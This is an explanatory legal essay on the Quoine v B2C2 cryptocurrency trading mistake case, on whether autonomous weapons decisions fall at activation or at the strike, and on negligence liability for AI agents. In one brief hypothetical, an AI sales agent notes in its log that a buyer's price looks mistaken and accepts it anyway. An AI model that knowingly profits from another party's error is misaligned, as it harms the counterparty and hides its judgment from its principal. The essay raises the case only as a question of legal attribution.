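A regulator can judge a firm's controls without determining what anyone was thinking, but a court may have to determine this to decide whether a particular trade is binding.

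### A fallback price

B2C2, an English company, traded cryptocurrencies as a market-maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell and earning the difference between the two prices. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, wrote nearly all of its trading program. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers already on an exchange. It could not run if there were too few, so by June 2016 Boonen had programmed it to offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each in that situation. In April 2017 the market price of an ether was about 0.04 bitcoin.

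Quoine, a Singapore company, ran one of the exchanges that B2C2 used and did about 98% of the market-making there. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped making new offers, and Quoine got no warning because the alert was switched off. Over the next six days the remaining offers ran out.

Late on 19 April, because so few offers were left, Quoine's system calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate. The trial judge counted seven trades and the appeal judges 13, but they agreed on the amounts.

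Boonen saw the trades the next morning, and at 6.15 he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". A notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that a mistake made the trades invalid.

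### Why the other side's knowledge matters

People are normally bound by contracts they regret. Suppose a shop accidentally lists a $1,000 laptop for $100. A customer who thinks it is a clearance sale can usually hold the shop to that price, since nobody could rely on a contract if the other side could get out of it by revealing a hidden mistake. But a customer who realises the price is wrong cannot, because they know the shop never meant to agree to it. Lawyers call an error like the shop's a *unilateral mistake*, meaning a mistake by one side only.

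In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew. Deliberately ignoring an obvious mistake counts as knowing. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court may set the contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, but that side must also have behaved unconscionably. The court can impose terms that protect innocent third parties.

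Nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened, because the programs made them late at night and the founders watched the trading only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting counted. If the courts had agreed, a firm could have escaped the rule on mistake by letting a program do its trading.

### Whose knowledge, and when

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, applied an instruction-time rule by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. He stressed that both sides' programs were *deterministic*, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input, and compared them to a kitchen blender. With a blender, the intention that matters is that of the cook using it. But a trading program runs long after anybody has made a decision about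 it, so the judge looked back to the programmer.

The judge therefore asked whether Boonen had believed, when he chose the fallback price, that nobody would ever trade at it except by mistake. He found that Boonen had not believed this, and had wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in very strange markets. Boonen thought such trades unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The judge found this part of the case "most troubling", but his finding about Boonen's belief meant that B2C2 won.

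Quoine appealed to the Singapore Court of Appeal, which decided *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* in 2020. Four of the five judges also started with the programmer, but they considered what he knew from the time he wrote the code until the programs made the contract. Otherwise a programmer could learn of another trader's mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and still plead that he hadn't known of the mistake when he wrote the code. Boonen had changed B2C2's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error, but the courts accepted that this was a coincidence. There was no evidence that he had noticed the offers running out.

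The majority's rule covers the same period as an interval rule but requires less of the person being judged. For the time after the programming, the majority considered what people actually learned and did, not what they would have learned by checking. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner was liable for not having a radio that would have received the forecast. B2C2 owed Quoine's customers no similar duty of care, because parties do not owe each other one when making a contract.

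The majority also rejected the common-law claim for a separate reason. The customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would not fail, and a wrong assumption about the circumstances is not enough to support the claim. They were not mistaken about the price in the contract, because both programs had worked as designed.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He thought such a trader would plainly have seen an error. Boonen was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could quickly see that the price had not moved elsewhere, and his email showed that he had recognised the error almost at once. Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them have not agreed to accept whatever they do when they plainly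 malfunction.

The majority gave the email much less weight because it showed what Boonen thought after the trades. If anything, it suggested that he had not planned them, since a man who had set a trap would be unlikely to report it. Both readings are reasonable, since the email is good evidence that the mistake was obvious but not that Boonen had meant to exploit it.

The differences between the three approaches would be clearer if Boonen had discovered on 18 April that Quoine's price feed was broken and had left his program running in the hope of a windfall. The trial judge's test, taken literally, would still have protected him, because he had written the fallback price long before. The majority would have counted his new knowledge against him, though they left open whether equity can help someone who was mistaken only about the circumstances. Mance would have undone the trades whether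 or not Boonen knew the feed was broken.

If nothing had gone wrong at Quoine and a sudden shortage had pushed ether to 10 bitcoin on every exchange, the trades would have stood under all three approaches. Under Mance's, they would have stood because a reasonable trader would have attributed the price to the market rather than to a computer fault.

### Foresight, windfalls and certainty

Lawyers criticised the trial judge's test before the appeal. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer pointed out that the last human input into a program must come before the mistake the program is later said to exploit, so it is hard to see how the programmer could have known about that mistake. Low and Mik thought it unrealistic to expect programmers to predict the future. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted both articles and replied that it is enough for a programmer to foresee the kind of mistake, rather than the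 particular one, and design the program to take advantage of it.

This answers the objection about timing, but it leaves a test that few claimants could meet. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by someone making a mistake. A programmer who expected 19 out of 20 such trades to result from errors would not have that knowledge. The test also favours people who think little about how their programs might go wrong. The finding that Boonen had not thought it through helped him, whereas in a negligence case it would normally count against him.

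Mance's test has the same weakness as any action-time rule, because it imagines a trader who knew at midnight what nobody at B2C2 knew. That matters less here than it would in a negligence claim, because Mance would only have made B2C2 give up a profit it had done nothing to earn, without blaming it or making it compensate anyone for an injury. Even so, undoing the trades might have cost B2C2 money, because its program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

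Those sales also illustrate the best argument for the majority, which is that traders need to know a sale is final. A trading program may resell what it has bought within seconds. If a court could later cancel the original purchase because the price looked absurd, a trader could not safely resell. The trial judge thought the "irreversible" clause made clear who bore the risk. He also listed seven things Quoine could have done differently, such as installing a circuit breaker to block abnormal prices or writing a clause that let it cancel abnormal trades. Quoine added such a clause in September 2017.

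Mance replied that certainty "is not everything". Parties could also protect themselves by contract against fraud and duress, but the law still helps those who have not. He added that a breakdown would not always be the exchange's fault, since a mouse, for example, might have eaten through the cable.

The majority's position is fairly convincing for an exchange, which can publish a rule that cancels any trade more than, say, 20% from the market price. Such a rule would give traders certainty and protection. The argument is weaker for two businesses whose AI agents deal with each other once, without a rulebook or a third party to enforce one.

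### When nobody chose the price

Both courts limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop as cases arose, particularly for artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Quoine had asked him to treat the programs as legal agents of the firms that used them, but he declined to decide whether they were.

An AI agent may respond differently to the same request on different days, and nobody writes out its decisions in advance. But determinism mattered less in *Quoine* than the judgments suggest. B2C2's program was entirely deterministic, yet its author did not foresee these trades because they depended on what other people's computers did. His state of mind was relevant because he had personally chosen the number 10, and the court could ask him why.

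Suppose a business owner tells an AI agent to sell surplus stock at the best price. A buyer's purchasing system malfunctions and offers 250 times the usual price, and the agent accepts. The owner never picked a price, and the developer of the underlying model knows nothing about the owner, the stock or the buyer. Working backwards from the sale to a programmer's purpose, as both courts did, would not help here.

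Part of the majority's approach would still work, because they referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, and the owner runs the agent. If the owner learned about the buyer's breakdown and let the agent carry on selling, the majority's reasoning would apply without much change. An owner who didn't check for a week would usually be safe, which gives owners an incentive not to check.

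An AI agent's records could create a problem that did not arise in *Quoine*. B2C2's program could not recognise an error in somebody else's offer, but an AI agent might write in its log that the buyer's price looks like a mistake and then accept it. If a human sales agent had thought that, agency law would often treat the owner as knowing it too. A court could extend that rule to the log. It could instead hold that only people can know things, so a recorded suspicion would not matter unless a person read it.

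Mance's test would be the easiest to apply, because it concerns the trade and not how the program produced it. A reasonable seller who saw an offer at 250 times the usual price would suspect an error, whether a fixed formula or an AI agent had accepted it. The test is less useful for smaller errors, because a buyer who offers twice the usual price might be desperate rather than mistaken.

### The United Nations model law

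In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact in whole or in part. It covers both deterministic systems and those whose output is not fixed in advance (UNCITRAL, 2025, text and official guide). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes what a system does to the person who uses it for that purpose. That person cannot avoid attribution just by showing that the result was unexpected.

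Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception. One party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, what the user could reasonably have expected depends on the circumstances when the system acts, not when it was set up.

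The drafters considered a separate rule on how to establish a party's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone deployed it, which is close to the trial judge's approach in *Quoine*. They dropped the idea because countries' laws vary so much, and left the question to judges.

Article 8 would have given Quoine a better argument than Singapore law did, since it does not require a mistake about a term or any unconscionable conduct. Quoine might still have lost. Its customers probably could not have expected to pay 250 times the market price, although its own risk notice warned that they might have to trade at a "very unfavorable price". The second condition, that B2C2 knew or should have known the customers did not expect this, is harder to apply. B2C2's founders could not reasonably have known about trades made while they were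 away from their screens, but anyone who looked at the trades would have known at once. Article 8 does not specify whether a court should consider what the founders could have known at the time or what they would have known if they had seen the trades. B2C2 could also have argued that the "irreversible" clause was an agreement to exclude the article.

The article would do little to help most people whose agents rely on outdated information. Suppose a shop's agent orders 500 lamps the shop doesn't need because its stock record is a month old. If 500 is a normal order, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake and the shop must pay. If the shop usually buys five, the supplier arguably should have asked. The exception depends on whether the other party could notice the error, and an order based on an outdated record usually looks normal.

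Businesses can settle the matter themselves, since article 8 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out standard terms for such contracts, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 working draft.

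## Autonomous weapons: whether the decision falls at activation or at the strike

B2C2's trading program sold ether at a price its author had chosen at least ten months earlier, and the Singapore judges disagreed about whether to examine his choice or the sale. Autonomous weapons raise the same question with lives at stake. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Activation is the instruction time, the strike is the action time, and the interval between them may last a few seconds or several days.

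Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. A landmine is a much cruder example, set off by the person who steps on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, counts both as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that most of these systems are currently used against missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can step in. The ICRC fears that armed forces are loosening these constraints.

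In the earlier warehouse example, a commander chose a particular building, so a court could ask whether anybody had checked it before the missile hit. The commander of an autonomous weapon chooses only a type of target, an area and a time period. Nobody knows in advance which object the weapon will strike, or when.

### A hundred square miles for a day

Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, describes a weapon that circles above an area of 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for enemy tanks, in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A strike on a tank in an open field in the middle of a battle will probably not hurt any civilians, but a strike on the same tank driving through a town may kill many. The commander cannot know at activation where the weapon will find the tank, and if nobody is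 watching when it strikes, nobody will notice the civilians.

Trumbull's other example is a drone that searches for armoured vehicles and dives into the one it finds. In tests it recognises them 99% of the time, but it mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

These figures do not tell a commander how dangerous a particular mission is, because that depends on what the drone comes across. Suppose there are 20 armoured vehicles and five school buses in the area, and the drone is equally likely to come across any of them. The chance that it strikes a bus is

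(5 × 0.10) ÷ (5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5%.

By the next morning, most of the armour has left and the school run has begun, so there are two armoured vehicles and 20 buses. The chance of striking a bus is now about 50%. The drone is the same and its test results are still accurate, but the commander's risk estimate is out of date.

Longer missions leave more time for such changes. If a column of refugees has a 2% chance of entering the area each hour, the chance that it enters during a 24-hour mission is about 38%. A larger area also makes its arrival more likely, because it contains more roads the refugees might take.

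Trumbull thinks a commander can often deal with this uncertainty without removing it. The drone could fly at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and stay at least 500 feet from every school, where the buses park. A smaller warhead would reduce harm to people near a real armoured vehicle. The commander still would not know where or when the drone would strike, but could be reasonably confident that the strike would be lawful. Trumbull adds that the law does not require certainty, and that conditions can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in flight.

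These precautions are sensible, but they also depend on information that can go out of date. In a war, school buses may carry families out of a town at night. A list of schools may be old, a danger that the Minab school strike of 2026 brought to wide attention. The commander also needs a drone with adjustable limits, so Trumbull addresses much of his advice to drone designers.

The type of target also affects how quickly its legal status can change. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will almost certainly still be one tomorrow. A hotel is a military objective only while it houses troops, and a civilian truck only while it carries soldiers or their supplies. A person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same in sensor data as one raising it to fire.

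Restricting a weapon to tanks and warships makes it much easier to predict whether its target will be lawful. It helps less in predicting how many civilians will be nearby, because the restriction allows strikes on tanks in towns as well as in fields.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon. It reasons that only humans may judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so before activation because no human helps select the target afterward. It finds support in a 1996 treaty on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

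The user must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The user must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes that are relevant. For Trumbull's tank-hunting weapon, that means considering every road and village in 100 square miles at every hour of the day. The ICRC accepts that nobody could do this without strict limits on the mission, which is its main argument for those limits.

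The ICRC also imposes duties between the instruction and the strike, so this is not purely an instruction-time rule. Users must keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions given beforehand "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". The weapon should let its user monitor the situation and switch it off in time. If it cannot, it must be able to destroy or disable itself. A commander cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying that the weapon was too fast if it was feasible to use a slower one that a human could have stopped.

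Under the ICRC's approach, a commander who made a careful assessment on Monday may still break the law on Tuesday by ignoring a report about refugees. But nobody assesses the particular tank that the weapon finds on Tuesday. The ICRC relies on the limits set on Monday to ensure that any tank the weapon finds will be a lawful target.

### Verifying a target that nobody has chosen yet

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argues that this is not enough. The duty to verify in article 57 applies to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the specific people or objects the weapon will hit. An officer may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

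Sari divides verification into four elements. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is that target. Sari calls the last element *individuation*. When a pilot attacks a bridge that headquarters has approved, individuation means making sure it is the right bridge.

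An operator can decide before launch that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, but cannot identify a particular radar that the weapon has yet to find. Sari concludes that nobody can fully perform the duty of verification at activation, and that the duty continues until a person or a machine has identified the actual target.

He uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might share the work. The Harpy flies to a chosen area and circles there, comparing any radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile systems. As soon as it finds a match, it dives at the source, but it breaks off the attack if the radar switches off. Humans have already made the legal decision by choosing what goes into the library, and the weapon picks out the individual radar. Its task is fairly simple because it recognises a radar by the same emissions that make it a target.

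The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and software trained on images. According to its manufacturer, the pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar weapon with much more autonomy. It would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery, rank what it finds, and follow one target until it strikes. It would recognise a gun by features that guns usually have, so its reliability would depend on how well those features distinguish guns from everything else. If it also adjusted those features as it learned, it might in effect change the operator's legal decision.

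Sari extends the argument to proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Nobody can weigh that harm without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is next to it. He sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send its information to a human to assess, which takes time. It could make the assessment itself, although current systems are not good enough at this. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian property nearby, which would make it far less useful in a town.

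Sari argues that if only humans may make legal assessments, and no human can assess a target the weapon has not yet found, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful. The ICRC would ban only some of them, so Sari thinks it must allow machines to carry out parts of the duty. He would go further and allow a machine to carry out all four elements, if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Where humans could feasibly verify targets better, he would normally require them to do so.

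The ICRC has a reasonable answer for simple cases. If everything in an area of sea that matches a certain signature is an enemy warship, a commander can judge all the targets at once, and it matters little which one the weapon finds. On that view, the sensor carries out a human decision, much like a fuse. For a Harpy over an isolated battlefield, the ICRC and Sari may well reach the same result. They differ more over weapons that search towns for several kinds of vehicle. The ICRC would rule these out where civilians are present, whereas Sari would ask how well the weapon performs.

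Sari's test depends on how sure an attacker must be, which countries disagree about. Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, France requires reasonable certainty, and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Trumbull's drone also shows how hard any of these standards would be to apply. When it reported a match on the first day, it was right about 97.5% of the time, which would probably meet all three standards. During the next morning's school run, it was right only about half the time, which would not meet even Norway's. Its software might report the same confidence on both days, since the number of buses on the road doesn't change how much any one of them looks like an armoured vehicle.

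Neither side can say how long an assessment stays valid. In a 2021 report that Sari cites, Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raised but did not settle how far ahead an attacker may make the required assessments, how long these stay valid after activation, and whether somebody must keep them up to date. A fixed number of hours would be a poor answer, because an assessment of an empty stretch of ocean may stay valid for days and one of a busy road junction for only a few minutes.

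### Fixing discretion in advance

In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful even if they are accurate. They borrow a principle from administrative law, under which officials with power over other people must consider each case and may not bind themselves to a rigid rule. A licensing officer, for example, should not reject every applicant from a certain street without reading the applications. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that an army has similar power over the people it might kill, so it owes them a decision that somebody could still reconsider. In their view, an autonomous weapon does not meet this duty because it only applies discretion that people exercised when they programmed and launched it.

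This argument explains why an outdated decision might wrong somebody even if it turns out to be correct. If a weapon kills an enemy soldier whom a human would also have chosen to attack, still nobody considered whether to spare that soldier. The argument resembles the rule that human agents must reconsider their instructions in light of what they know when they act.

But armies have always fixed some decisions in advance. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and a missile crew may have no way to stop a missile in its last few minutes. Lieblich and Benvenisti could reply that somebody at least considered those particular targets shortly beforehand. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, so it supports limiting the time between the decision and the strike better than a complete ban. Their argument is also much weaker for a Phalanx gun shooting at a missile, because the target is not a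 person whose interests someone should consider.

The international lawyer Marco Sassòli takes a more permissive view. As Sari quotes him, planners may be far from an attack in both time and place, provided they define the parameters and make sure the robot "has the information necessary to apply such parameters". The second condition is harder to meet. The commander in Trumbull's example may have set good parameters, but the drone receives no information about the start of the school run.

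Nathan Wood and Kevin Jon Heller defend autonomous weapons in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems: A Clarification* (2023), Wood argues that the usual definitions are so broad that they include weapons armed forces have used for decades. Anyone who condemns the whole category must therefore condemn those too, or explain what is wrong with the newer ones. This is a good reply to sweeping objections, but it does not help much with a new weapon that searches a city for a week.

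Heller's *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they often see what they expect to see. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law of war better than humans do. He may be right about tasks such as recognising a tank, at which computers are improving quickly and people are not. But a tired soldier can still learn by radio that refugees have entered the town. A fair comparison would therefore include how each receives new information as well as how accurately each shoots.

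### The responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier had done it deliberately. The weapon cannot be guilty. The commander did not intend the deaths, the operator followed procedure, and the programmers did not know the weapon would be used there. Critics call this a *responsibility gap*.

Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that prosecutors could seldom prove that a commander or programmer had the required state of mind, and that victims who sued would face legal immunities for armed forces and their contractors. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), likewise argued that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly.

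Trumbull's commander flies the drone at night, away from schools, and it hits a bus that is unexpectedly carrying families out of town. If the precautions were reasonable, the commander is not guilty, but neither is a pilot who makes the same mistake. This gap in responsibility exists wherever the law excuses reasonable mistakes, whether or not a machine is involved.

In the other situation, a weapon attacks a group of soldiers who are clearly surrendering. A human who saw their raised hands and fired would be a war criminal. Here nobody saw them, so nobody knew they were surrendering, and the gap exists only because a machine replaced a person who would have known. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would prevent most such cases.

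Prosecutors would have a better case against a commander who knew about the school run and launched the drone anyway, despite an even chance of hitting a bus. That commander is plainly reckless, but recklessness is probably not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. The Yugoslavia tribunal, however, held in *Galić* that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. The same launch might therefore be a crime before one court but not another, for reasons unrelated to the drone's autonomy.

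A commander can also become culpable between activation and the strike, by learning that refugees have entered the area and not switching the weapon off, just as the manager did by leaving the gas schedule running after reading about the repair crew. If the weapon has no off switch, the commander can't stop it, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the decision to use it. Without a further rule, armed forces could reduce their commanders' legal exposure by buying weapons that nobody can recall. The ICRC's position that attackers may have to choose a weapon they can stop is a useful safeguard against this.

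Command responsibility, the doctrine in article 28 of the Rome Statute, applies poorly to machines, because it requires a crime and a machine cannot commit one. A commander also cannot punish a weapon, and Human Rights Watch doubted that commanders could foresee an unpredictable weapon's violations in time to prevent them. The doctrine can still apply to a general whose operators commit crimes by launching drones over a town.

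Courts could stretch the doctrine of command responsibility by treating a weapon as a subordinate and asking whether its commander should have known that it would attack civilians. In practice, this would make it a crime to supervise a weapon carelessly. A legislature that wants such a crime would do better to create it explicitly and specify whether it covers only launching the weapon or also leaving it active.

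States can also be liable without any individual being guilty. Crootof proposed that a state should compensate the victims of serious violations by its autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. She called this a *war tort*. The proposal would give victims a way to seek compensation and encourage states to buy safer weapons. It would not satisfy people who think that somebody should go to prison, and victims would still need a court or commission able to order a state to pay.

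### Limits on time and area

Treaties already limit how long some very simple autonomous weapons may work. A 1907 Hague convention prohibits unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control. Under the 1996 mines treaty, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. Most states decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997.

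Under these limits, a mine stops working after a set time, whether or not anyone notices that conditions have changed. By then, its owner may no longer know who is nearby. But a fixed period is only a rough safeguard, because a mine can kill a farmer on its first day.

The US Department of Defense applies a more flexible rule in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the January 2023 version, a weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing, which is a form of reauthorisation. The directive sets no maximum duration or area, so a commander who intended a week-long search would comply. The department can also change the directive, because it is a policy and not a treaty.

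The ICRC wants a new treaty that limits the duration, area and scale of each operation. The treaty would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would require effective supervision. These limits would allow Trumbull's 24-hour search over a desert or an ocean, but hardly ever over 100 square miles containing towns. Armed forces may object that this would ban the weapon from many of the places where they most expect to fight. The ICRC largely intends this, because conditions change fastest in those places.

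### The Geneva talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023, their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group then worked on a draft known as the rolling text. In one version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group stressed that agreement on any part was provisional until it agreed on the whole document, and that it had not decided what kind of instrument the text might become.

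Sari summarises the version of 5 June 2026, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Paragraph 12 requires human judgment and control, but not constant direct control. The appropriate degree depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Paragraph 12A calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", but doesn't specify whether that person must assess each target or may approve a whole mission in advance. Paragraph 18 keeps people and states responsible for their decisions throughout the weapon's life, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

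The text therefore leaves open whether the decision falls at activation or at the strike. The ICRC could read paragraph 12A as requiring a human to complete the legal work before launch, while Sari could read it as requiring a human to answer for work that a machine partly performs. Governments had reasons to leave the text vague. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant control in every phase of a weapon's use.

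In August 2026 the ICRC called the group's draft report a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, although it still wanted to add a ban on targeting people. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to another United Nations transcript. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, calls the final report heavily watered down and blames those two countries for the changes.

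The treaty's members held their review conference in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the meeting. One proposal would have had states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

In Løvold's account, the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. At about 2 a.m. the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither. The members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the members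 could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference set no limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover.

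## Negligence, agency and product law applied to AI agents since 2024

Suppose the business owner sues the firm that provides the payment agent. The firm's lawyer argues that nobody could have foreseen a payment to a stolen account, because thieves took it over only on Wednesday. The owner's lawyer replies that an agent left running for several days might foreseeably act on outdated facts. Both are right, so the result may depend on which description of the event the court uses. Courts had the same difficulty with the burned wharf in Sydney and the burned boy in Edinburgh. The difficulty is greater with AI agents because the exact path from instruction to harm is often new.

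*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers. The group distinguished the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it happens, and noted that liability does not usually require the defendant to have foreseen the manner. In the invoice example, the type of harm is money sent to the wrong place, and the theft of the account is part of the manner.

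Some members of the group went further and suggested that agents' unpredictability is itself foreseeable, since everyone knows about it. That would make almost any harm foreseeable, and the group noted that foreseeability would remain a problem unless courts defined a type of harm. "An agent may act on outdated facts" is a more useful description than "an agent may do something strange" because it suggests a precaution, such as checking the account number again before paying.

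### Duty, breach and causation

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) proposes how American courts should choose the description when an AI agent injures someone and the victim sues the agent's developer. The choice matters most at the duty stage, when a judge decides whether the developer owed a duty and can end the case before a jury hears it.

States differ in how they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. Oregon courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage, so Abungu's proposal would change nothing there. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but may set it aside for policy reasons. Abungu would allow that only in extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. Abungu would have them ask only whether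 someone suffered a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's agent.

In Abungu's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. In a state that examines duty closely, the developer might win before trial with this argument, but under Abungu's rule the case would continue.

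Abungu would leave breach to the jury, as courts do now. Jurors need not find that the defendant could foresee the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risks, though they owe very different damages. Likewise, two developers that sell agents with no check for outdated facts may be equally careless, even if only one of the agents ever encounters an account that has changed.

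Abungu would also keep the current causation rules, under which a claim can fail because the chain of events was unexpected. A developer that loses the argument about description before the judge can therefore repeat it to the jury. Abungu accepts this because the jury will have heard the evidence. Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, would have courts use the broad description at the causation stage, which would give victims more protection.

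Abungu justifies favouring victims at the duty stage on the ground that developers choose what to leave out of a design. The engineer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the water comes from. Developers of AI agents similarly aim for accuracy and give up the ability to explain or predict what the system does. Abungu argues that this unpredictability should not let them escape liability.

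This argument is weaker than it looks for AI agents in general, because the developer's choice was often between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu mentions simpler alternatives, such as decision trees, but nobody could build a general-purpose office assistant out of one. The argument is much stronger when an agent acts on outdated information. Developers decide whether an agent rereads a supplier's record before paying, and they can add that step without understanding how the model works.

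### Whether liability would become too wide

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, and only agents that work with little or no human oversight. The duty may still seem too broad, because a developer would owe it to anyone its agent might injure, anywhere and by any route. Abungu replies that the developer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a harder objection to dropping foreseeability from duty. They argue that making people pay for harm they could not foresee will not make them more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu finds this fairly persuasive but incomplete, because easier access to court helps injured people even if it prevents no accidents, and it might encourage developers to use more transparent models.

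Another drawback is that more cases would reach juries, who know how things turned out. Abungu relies on the rule that jurors must consider what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but a judge's warning did not cure hindsight bias in the mock trial about the flooded city. Careful developers would probably lose some cases they should win. That may be acceptable when judges would otherwise dismiss good claims over a fatal injury, but much less so when the loss is a misdirected payment.

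Abungu's rule would not cover the invoice, because the loss is purely financial. It could cover the gas valve if an AI agent ran the schedule and injured the repair crew. The developer might still argue that there was no misuse, misalignment or malfunction, because the agent did what the manager had told it to do. But a court could reasonably apply the rule, because Abungu describes misalignment as unintended behaviour that conflicts with human intentions, and nobody intended to send gas into an occupied pipe. Explicitly adding outdated instructions and information to the list would be safer.

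### Sorting cases by their plans

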